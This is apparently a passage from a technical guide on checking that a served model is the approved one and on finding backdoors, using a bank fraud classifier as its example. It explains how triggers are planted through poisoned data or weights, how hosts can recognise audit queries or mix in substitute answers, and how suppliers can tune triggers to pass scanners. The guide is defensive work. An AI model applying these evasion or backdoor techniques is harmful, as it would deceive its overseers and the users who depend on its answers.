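| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.3% | 0.01% | 83 |
| Stop signs misread as one chosen sign | 2.2% | under 0.01% | 77 |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.9% | 4.7% | 126 |

In the first row, ordinary inputs revealed the change more often than the warning about secret triggers would suggest. A set of 21 failed to reveal it only 1 percent of the time, which implies that about one in five ordinary inputs changed class. Retraining had added the backdoor but also changed other answers, and the face classifier was only 75 percent accurate to begin with. OneFlip changes ordinary answers far less. A sensitive input that strongly activates the altered neuron might still reveal the single changed weight, but He and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack.

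### Harmless differences and the tolerance

The same network can give different answers to the same input when a service's hardware changes. He and colleagues claim that the answer is always the same and that their method therefore never raises a false alarm, which is too optimistic for such a service. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may process one request alone and the next in a batch of 32, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU divides up a long sum. A different chip may use another order. With 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant decimal digits, the differences are much larger.

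The bank should therefore measure the harmless variation before it sets a tolerance. It can send each canary to the approved model a thousand times, covering every type of hardware and batch size that the service uses. If the log-odds never vary by more than 0.0004, a tolerance of 0.001 leaves some room. The team then changes a test copy of the model by the smallest amount it wants to detect and confirms that the log-odds for at least one canary move by more than the tolerance. It has to repeat the measurement whenever the hardware or a software library changes.

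If the service returns only a class, the team can allow a set number of changed answers instead. Suppose harmless variation changes each canary's class once in 1,000 tries. With 22 canaries an hour and an alarm for any change, the bank would get a false alarm about every two days. If the alarm requires two changed answers, the bank would need 38 canaries an hour for the same 90 percent chance of detection, but would get only about six false alarms a year. The most sensitive inputs cause most of the false alarms, because rounding alone can change the class of an input close to the boundary between two classes.

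### When the host recognises the test

All of these tests fail if the host can tell them from ordinary requests. The host can then keep a copy of the approved model to answer the tests and use the altered model for everyone else. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, examined how easily a host could recognise test inputs designed by five methods, including the one from 2019. They trained a classifier to recognise each method's inputs from features the model already computes.

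The next table covers four of the methods. Hoque and colleagues made 270 altered models using compression, backdoors, bit flips and other changes, and counted how often the class assigned to test inputs changed. The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing ten changed answers when the host filters out the tests it recognises.

| Test inputs | Changed class, no filter | Changed class, with filter | Queries needed with filter |
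|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |
| Sensitive inputs (He and colleagues) | 13.0% | 0.01% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |

Without a filter, about 120 of the 2019 inputs would have been enough, roughly half the number of ordinary images needed, but a filter makes them almost useless. The 13 percent success rate is also far below the rates that He and colleagues reported, probably because they picked the best few from 500 candidates and tested fewer kinds of change.

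Some detection is unavoidable because a host can run each query through both the approved model and a deliberately altered one, and suspect a test whenever the two disagree. If test inputs change class more often than ordinary inputs by a margin $\Delta$, Hoque and colleagues prove that a host can tell them apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on tests and on ordinary inputs) of at least $(1+\Delta)/2$. For the 2019 method, this bound is only 53 percent, yet the trained classifier recognised 99.8 percent of the method's inputs. Most of the clues must therefore come from the way the method alters images, and a better design might hide them. Hoque and colleagues tried to build such a design, but its successfully altered inputs changed class only 7.2 percent of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images.

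The choice of test inputs thus depends on whom the bank suspects. Sensitive inputs need fewer queries if an outsider may have altered the model at an honest host, but ordinary inputs are better if the host itself may cheat. PublicCheck did keep its advantage in one test, where the host had trained its filter on MiSentry's inputs, but a reviewer can't count on the host making that mistake.

A bank that owns the model can run a stronger check by recomputing the host's answers to real payments after the host has returned them. The host can't recognise test inputs because the bank uses only real payments. An ordinary computer can score a million payments with a logistic regression in a few seconds, so the bank could check every answer each night, and would even find the florist's payment on the day someone used it. With a large network, it could check a random 1 percent of the answers.

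### Services with random answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give completely different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* therefore uses a two-sample test, like the tests that compare two batches of inputs. The reviewer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

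If the prompt asks for a colour, the trusted copy might answer "blue" 60 percent of the time and "red" 40 percent, while the service does the reverse. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the same source then match 52 percent of the time and two from different sources 48 percent, so the squared maximum mean discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. For longer texts, the test compares the answers piece by piece instead of requiring an exact match.

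*Model Equality Testing* (2024) used a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. It also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. The test can't distinguish a secretly compressed model from an added instruction or an unusual sampling setting, so this result doesn't show that 11 providers cheated.

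Later audits try to distinguish replaced models from harmless changes in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that uses 80 queries. It flagged 78 percent of cases in which the provider had replaced the model and 8 percent of cases in which the provider had only slightly changed the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If one service in ten replaced its model and the rest made only that small temperature change, about half the flagged services would be false alarms. The method also flagged 61 percent of legitimate changes to the amount of reasoning, so its low false-alarm rate applies only to small temperature changes.

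*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts they sent.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a dishonest provider can pass an audit: compressing the model, recognising the auditor's benchmark questions, hiding detailed outputs, and randomly mixing answers from the real model and a cheaper substitute. Mixing works well because the discrepancy shrinks faster than the share of substituted answers. If the service in the colour example uses the substitute for one request in ten, the discrepancy falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers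 to detect it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case for models with public weights. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and computes how likely it would be to produce each word of the service's answers. A substitute model will occasionally choose a word that the advertised model would almost never use. The method must allow for every legitimate combination of settings, because honest providers choose their own and usually don't document them. This makes the test fairer to honest providers but makes cheating harder to detect.

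### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces guesses from answers with a signed report from the machine. A protected chip keeps a register $R$ that software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice. Before each component starts, the one already running computes its digest and extends the register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and the double bar joins two values. The components might be the firmware, the operating system, the serving program and the model folder. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with $R$. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. The bank checks that the signature comes from a key that the chip's maker has certified, and that $R$ matches the expected value for the approved components.

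A report covers only what the software measured. If the serving program loads its weights after the last measurement, the report will be valid whichever model the program loads. The report also describes the model only at the moment of loading, so guarding against later changes requires other protection, such as encrypted memory that the host's administrators can't read or write. The bank also has to know that its answers come from the machine in the report, because otherwise the host could send a report from one machine and answers from another. Usually the machine in the report creates a key pair, includes the public key in the report and uses the private key for the connection.

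The bank no longer has to trust the host's software outside the measured part, but it must still trust the chip maker, the measured software and the physical security of the building. Attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited physical access to servers. In one, TEE.fail, researchers put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. They recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, including in some cases the keys that sign attestation reports, and showed that such keys could make an unprotected NVIDIA GPU workload look protected. Another attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 device on older DDR4 memory.

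Both attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD do not promise to resist. Attestation is therefore still good evidence that a network intruder has not tampered with the model. It is weaker evidence that the hosting company has not, because its staff can open the server.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the customer's input. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model, and a provider that used other weights would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

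Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it because random tests expose errors. To check that a matrix $C$ is the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$, a reviewer can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $Cr = A(Br)$. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector instead of one much longer multiplication of two matrices, and a wrong $C$ almost always fails if the random numbers come from a large range. Proof systems apply similar tests to every step of the model and add cryptography that hides the weights.

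Producing the proof takes a lot of work. The table gives published times for language models, measured on different hardware.

| Proof system | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 7 billion | one token | 2,646 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | one run of the model | 388 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | one run of the model | 803 s |
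| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 125 million | 512 tokens | 15.7 s |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 s |

The first and third rows come from *DiFR* (2025), which estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days if every token needed its own proof. The second row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured 2.36 seconds to check such a proof. The proofs in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) are about training, but they include a run of the model, so their times indicate what current methods can do. Processing 512 tokens together avoids a separate proof for each one. Two minutes is still too slow for a chat but might be acceptable for an occasional audit.

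*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, with proofs of a few kilobytes. Many machines can therefore work at once, which avoids some of the waiting but doesn't reduce the total work.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that is faster but less certain. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network for the customer to check. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds and the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Because the customer sees only part of the computation, one check could miss a change to a few weights. Each check also reveals some weights, so a provider that wants to keep its model secret would have to limit the number of checks.

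A fraud classifier with 31 numbers needs far less computation than any model in the table, so proving time shouldn't be an obstacle. A bank that holds the weights can check the answers by recomputing them. If it instead buys predictions from a vendor that keeps its model secret, it could ask the vendor to commit to the version the bank tested and to prove that a random sample of answers, chosen afterwards, came from that version. The proof should also cover the preprocessing and the threshold.

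## Looking for hidden behaviour in a model of unknown history

Signatures, canary inputs and attestation all compare a model with an approved version. If the approved version already contains a backdoor, a model that matches it will still pass. A bank that buys or downloads its fraud model, or pays another company to train it, has no clean original to compare it with, so a reviewer has to look for hidden behaviour in the model itself.

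A logistic regression offers few hiding places. Each feature moves the logit by a fixed amount whatever the other features are, so a backdoor would need a large weight on something that almost never occurs, such as a rare currency. A reviewer can find that by reading 31 numbers. But suppose the bank buys a neural network with 50,000 weights. One of its neurons could compute

$$\max(0,\; u + v - 1)$$

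where $u$ is 1 for a payment to a florist, $v$ is 1 for a payment in Icelandic krónur, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron outputs 1 only when both conditions hold. If it feeds the logit with a weight of −10, the fraud probability of such a payment drops from 0.5 to 0.00005. A thief who runs a sham florist that charges in krónur could then use stolen cards there all day.

### How a backdoor gets in

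A supplier can write such a neuron into the weights by hand, but it is easier to create one through training. The supplier copies a few thousand known frauds, changes the shop and the currency in the copies, labels them "honest" and adds them to the training data. The training algorithm then finds weights that fit these examples along with all the others.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first well-known demonstration of planting hidden behaviour in a neural network. They copied some training images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the corner of each copy and gave the copies a false label. They ran 90 trials, one for each pair of true and false digits. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the false label to more than 99.9 percent of images with the bright pixel. They also trained a classifier of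 American road signs to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs, which it did 90 percent of the time. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a version trained on unaltered data.

An accuracy test misses the backdoor, as canary inputs do, because the trigger is too rare to turn up. Even if the test data include a payment to a florist in krónur, the payment is almost certainly honest, so the model's answer is correct. Only a fraud that carries the trigger would expose the backdoor. If one ordinary payment in ten million has the trigger and one in a thousand is a fraud, a test set of 100,000 payments has about a one in 100,000 chance of including such a fraud.

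Adapting a purchased model to new data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored classifier for American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9 percent accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than one built from a model without the backdoor, but only 61.6 percent accurate on signs with the trigger. In another version, they found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before retraining. Accuracy dropped to 45.1 percent on signs with the trigger and 68.3 percent on ordinary signs.

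### What a search requires

The methods for finding or removing backdoors differ in what the reviewer must have.

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Correctly labelled ordinary inputs | A separate search for each class |
| Classifier trained on weights | Weights | Dozens to hundreds of clean and backdoored models | Training those models, then little per scan |
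| Litmus patterns | Answers only | Hundreds of clean and backdoored models | Training those models, then a few queries per scan |
| Activation clustering | Internal activations | The model's training data | One pass through the data |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | Weights, and permission to change them | Correctly labelled ordinary inputs | Much less than training from scratch |

A buyer may struggle to meet even the requirements that look modest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the methods it reviews for inspecting a finished model all assume access to a set of benign samples. The bank has plenty, because it can use its past payments once the dispute period has ended. A company that bought a face-recognition model because it had no pictures of its own would find this requirement harder to meet.

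### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor creates a shortcut. In a clean road-sign classifier, it takes a large change to make every picture look like a speed-limit sign. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a small sticker is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such shortcuts:

1. Pick a class $t$. Define a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and change every test picture $x$ to $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was.
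2. Adjust the pattern and the mask to minimise
$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$
over a set of clean pictures. The first term is large when the model $f$ doesn't put the changed pictures in class $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, or the size of the trigger. The software tunes $\lambda$ so that at least 99 percent of the pictures end up in class $t$.
3. Repeat this for every class, which gives one trigger size $s_t$ per class.
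4. Flag any class with an unusually small trigger.

For the last step, Wang and colleagues calculate an anomaly index for each class by dividing its trigger size's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median distance. They flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose five classes have trigger sizes of 20, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median size is 100, the distances from it are 80, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the median distance is 5. The first class has an index of 80/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, so it is probably the target of a backdoor.

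In tests on six backdoored image classifiers and their six clean counterparts, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2. Six clean models are too few, however, to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 39 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of no false alarms among six. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in one backdoored model and one class in another. A full search of a face classifier with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising classes early.

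An attacker can exploit detection software's assumption that triggers are small and rare. On road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor, because the infected classes no longer stood out. If a trigger works only on inputs from one class, the software has to search every pair of classes.

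The fraud model poses an even more basic problem because it has only two classes. With trigger sizes of 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both distances are 40, so both classes get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two unequal sizes give the same index, so the outlier test can never flag a two-class model. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) confirm that earlier methods of this kind don't apply to such models. They replace the comparison between classes with a measure of transferability, which is how often a small change that flips the model's prediction on one input also flips it on others. They report that one threshold works across different kinds of data and attacks, and the method needs neither the training data nor clean models for comparison.

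Even with a suitable test, a search on the fraud model may find shortcuts that nobody planted. Reducing the amount to £1 might make the model classify nearly every known fraud as honest, because most £1 payments are honest. The reviewer would have to restrict the search to changes that keep the fraud worth committing.

### Scanners that learn from other models

Another approach is to train many models, half of them with backdoors, and then train a second classifier, the scanner, to tell the two groups apart. The scanner can examine the models' weights or only their outputs. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that uses outputs, called Universal Litmus Patterns. Training produces the scanner together with a few artificial inputs, chosen so that clean and backdoored models respond to them differently. The reviewer later runs the suspect model on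 those inputs and passes its outputs to the scanner.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the largest tests of backdoor scanners. The teams submitted software, and NIST ran it on models that the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results in detail. The table gives the AUROC of one scanner trained on weights and the best AUROC from trigger reconstruction.

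| Models scanned | Scanner trained on weights | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Road-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Android app classifiers, 2023 | – | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The weight scanner did well on the 2022 object detectors but no better than guessing on the 2023 ones. The 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, while the 2023 round mixed several of each, so the scanner had less of a shared pattern to learn. It scored only 0.71 on models for network-traffic records, which probably resemble payments more than pictures do. TrojAI ranked scanners by AUROC and by cross-entropy, which also penalises overconfident answers. Neither measure shows how many backdoored models a scanner catches at a false-alarm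 rate the bank could accept, so a reviewer should ask the vendor for that figure.

Two models that behave alike can look unrelated to a scanner trained on weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights to different places in the file without changing any of the network's answers. One TrojAI team sorted the weights within each layer by size before comparing models. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, this raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of road-sign classifiers adapted from ready-made networks, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80, because the positions of those weights had contained useful information.

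The bank might be able to use this method, since a small network for payments takes little time to train. It could train 100 clean copies of the supplier's design and 100 with planted triggers. In a test on classifiers of clothing pictures, 20 training models were enough for an AUROC above 0.95, and the scanner still reached up to 0.99 on a trigger it hadn't seen in training. But several teams' scanners for one round of image classifiers did poorly on models from the rounds before and after it.

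Clean models also caused false alarms. A classifier trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural Trojans". An attacker can use one as easily as a planted backdoor, so such an alarm is still worth investigating, although it doesn't show whether the supplier was honest.

Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find, and they can still be useful to an attacker. A thief with thousands of stolen cards, for example, could accept a trigger that worked for a third of them. TrojAI normally required triggers in its language models to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Four scanners with a perfect AUROC on those models also examined a small set that included 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. But on an earlier set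 of question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 in the median case.

### Scanning language models for a planted answer

A trigger for a language model can be any phrase, so there are too many possibilities to search. BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's two rounds on language models, looks for the planted answer instead. This answer is a fixed sentence that the backdoored model learned during training, and each word in it strongly predicts the next. BAIT adds each possible first word in turn to a set of ordinary prompts. If one of these words leads to the same high-probability continuation whatever the prompt, the model probably contains a backdoor.

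The developers tested BAIT on 125 language models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's public interface. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger. The triggers were random words and phrases, and some attacks needed one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The planted answers were fixed texts, mostly of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways has no fixed sentence to recover, so success on these tests is weak evidence that BAIT would find it.

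### Activations as evidence

If the supplier hands over the training data, a reviewer can use activation clustering, proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). The software runs all training examples with the same label through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer and splits them into two groups. In the fraud model, most payments labelled "honest" get that answer because they look normal, while the poisoned ones get it because of the florist and the currency. The poisoned payments therefore activate different neurons and may form a small separate group. Someone then has to inspect that group, since honest payments can also form clusters, such as card and online purchases.

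If examples of the trigger are available, reviewers can use a simpler method called a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of one layer. For the TrojAI language models of 2024, Reese and colleagues trained probes to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and the best layer gave an average AUROC of 0.935. Most of the signal had appeared by the fourth layer. The bank could use a probe after an attack to find other payments with the same trigger, but it couldn't use one to find an unknown trigger, because training the probe requires examples of that trigger.

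### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning an infected model on clean data often leaves the trigger working. A reviewer who skips the search and fine-tunes every purchased model as a precaution may therefore leave some of them infected. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after one round of training on clean data alone, and after one round in which they added the reconstructed trigger to some of the training pictures but kept the correct labels.

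| Model | Before | After training on clean pictures | After training with the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, poisoned data | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces of 65 people, poisoned data | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, trigger built around chosen neurons | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |

Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the weights that respond to it. In the last model, the attackers had linked the trigger to a few specific neurons, and ordinary training disrupted that link more easily.

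Pruning switches off neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. On the road-sign model, removing 30 percent of the neurons in one layer almost eliminated the attack and reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points. On the third model in the table, the same pruning left the original trigger working 87.3 percent of the time, because the reconstructed trigger that guided the pruning had activated different neurons from the original.

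TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the treatment removed multiplied by the share of accuracy that it kept. For the road-sign model in the table, fidelity is about 0.02 for clean pictures and 0.96 for training with the reconstructed trigger. For clean models, the score counts only the accuracy kept, so a treatment that damages them scores lower. This matters to a buyer who treats every model, because most are probably clean. In one TrojAI test, a simple pruning method left clean models with an accuracy of only 51 percent.

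Selective Amnesia, a method from the same programme, doesn't need the trigger. It trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model has lost both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing is left.

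### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Its two main results cover different models and different kinds of access.

The first applies to any model, but only to reviewers who can send inputs and see answers. The supplier uses a digital signature scheme, like those that protect model files:

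1. The supplier creates a key pair and builds the signature check, with the public key, into the model.
2. For each input, the model reads some of the less important digits as a signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants.
4. The supplier can turn almost any input into a trigger by using the private key to fill in those digits.

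A tester would see a difference from the clean model only by finding an input with a valid signature, which means forging the signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, no feasible number of queries will reveal the difference. But a reviewer who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The second result covers certain models that learn over random features, and it holds even if the reviewer has the weights, the network design and the training data. To train such a model, the supplier draws a large set of features at random, and the algorithm then learns only how to combine them. In the attack, the supplier follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the features from a secretly altered distribution that nobody can efficiently tell from the correct one. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove the same for ordinary neural networks,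 in which training adjusts every layer.

A payment may hold too little information for the first construction, which has to fit a digital signature into the input. A thief can choose the amount, the second at which to pay and the shop. With 100,000 possible amounts, 86,400 seconds in a day and 10,000 shops, there are about 86 trillion combinations, or 46 bits. An ordinary digital signature takes several hundred bits, which would easily fit in a photograph or a CV. This limit gives the bank little protection, because the florist trigger uses no cryptography and random queries would still almost never find it.

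An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than a supplier who controls the whole training process. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. If the training algorithm can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger can learn it by running the same algorithm. If the rule is too hard to learn, the training algorithm can't install it. In experiments on four language models, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the rule was simple and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

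The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and examples with and without the trigger, but a reviewer usually lacks such examples before an attack. It also covers only reconstructing a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists. For the bank, the proof means that after a series of florist frauds, analysts could probably work out the rule if someone had planted it through mislabelled data, but might never do so if the supplier had tampered with the weights or the random numbers used in training.

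### Removal without detection, in theory

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The method builds on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets one compute the answer for a given input from the answers for random inputs.

A linear score gives a simple example. Suppose the correct logit is $z = -5 + 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the supplier has made the model return −9 for the input (1, 0), where the correct value is −2. The bank never sends that input. It picks random numbers, say (2, 4), and asks for the logits at (1, 0) + (2, 4) = (3, 4), at (2, 4) and at (0, 0). The model returns 6, 3 and −5. For a linear score,

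$$z(x) = z(x+r) - z(r) + z(0)$$

and so the correct logit is 6 − 3 − 5 = −2. The supplier couldn't have prepared for this, because the bank chose the numbers $r$ after the model was finished. If a few of the random inputs happen to hit triggers, the bank can repeat the calculation with other numbers and take the median.

The "global mitigation" of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues removes all backdoors at once, provided the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. This roughly means that a few strong wave-like patterns account for most of the relationship between inputs and correct answers. The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But a bank can't easily verify that fraud follows so simple a rule, and if fraud did, the bank could probably train an adequate model itself. The method's queries may also combine payments at random into impossible inputs that the schema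 rejects.

### A fraud model from a supplier

The value of a clean scan depends on the scanner's detection rate $d$, its false-alarm rate $f$ and the share $\pi$ of comparable models that contain a backdoor. The chance that a model with a clean scan is backdoored is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the bank thinks that one such supplier in 100 would plant a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. A clean scan then lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But the scanner's developers measured the 90 percent on triggers they had chosen. A dishonest supplier can run the same public scanner before delivery and keep changing the trigger until the scan comes out clean. If the scanner then flags dishonest suppliers' models only 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for clean models, a clean scan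 leaves the risk at 1 percent.

An alarm also needs follow-up, because with the first set of numbers only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. If the scanner reconstructs a trigger, the bank can apply it to a few hundred known frauds and check whether the model starts classifying them as legitimate.

The training data can provide much better evidence than the weights. To plant the florist trigger, the supplier may have needed 2,000 examples of it among a million training payments. In ordinary traffic, such a combination would appear about once in ten million payments. The reviewer doesn't know which combination to look for, but a program can count every pair of categories in the training data and list those that are far more common there than in the bank's own payments. A supplier could make this search harder by spreading the trigger over more features.

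A supplier can also hand over a clean dataset and train on another one, so the bank should repeat the training using the supplied data, code, settings and random numbers. A network of 50,000 weights is small enough to train on an ordinary processor with a fixed order of calculations, which avoids the tiny differences that make GPU training hard to reproduce. If the result matches the delivered weights exactly, the supplier didn't edit them after training. The bank should also choose the random seed itself and check how the code uses the random numbers, since the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues depends on tampering with them.

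If the supplier refuses to share its data, the bank can train its own model from scratch on its own payments. It must not start from the supplier's weights, because fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. The bank may lose some accuracy, especially if the supplier learned from the frauds of many banks, so it could keep both models and ask for confirmation whenever either one flags a payment. If the bank's model catches 70 percent of frauds, it would catch roughly that share of the florist frauds too, and a run of payments that only this model flags would lead analysts to the trigger. Using both models would produce more false alarms, up to the sum of their separate totals.

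Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on data and provenance with filtering and monitoring in service, because no single safeguard is enough. The bank can also limit what the model may decide alone. Suppose it asks for confirmation of every payment above £200, and of every payment after the third in a day to a shop that the cardholder hasn't used before, whatever the fraud probability. An attacker with a perfect trigger could then take at most £600 a day from each stolen card through the sham florist without confirmation. This limit works equally well against a crude backdoor and a cryptographic one, and the bank can estimate how many extra confirmations it would require by applying the rule to last month's payments.
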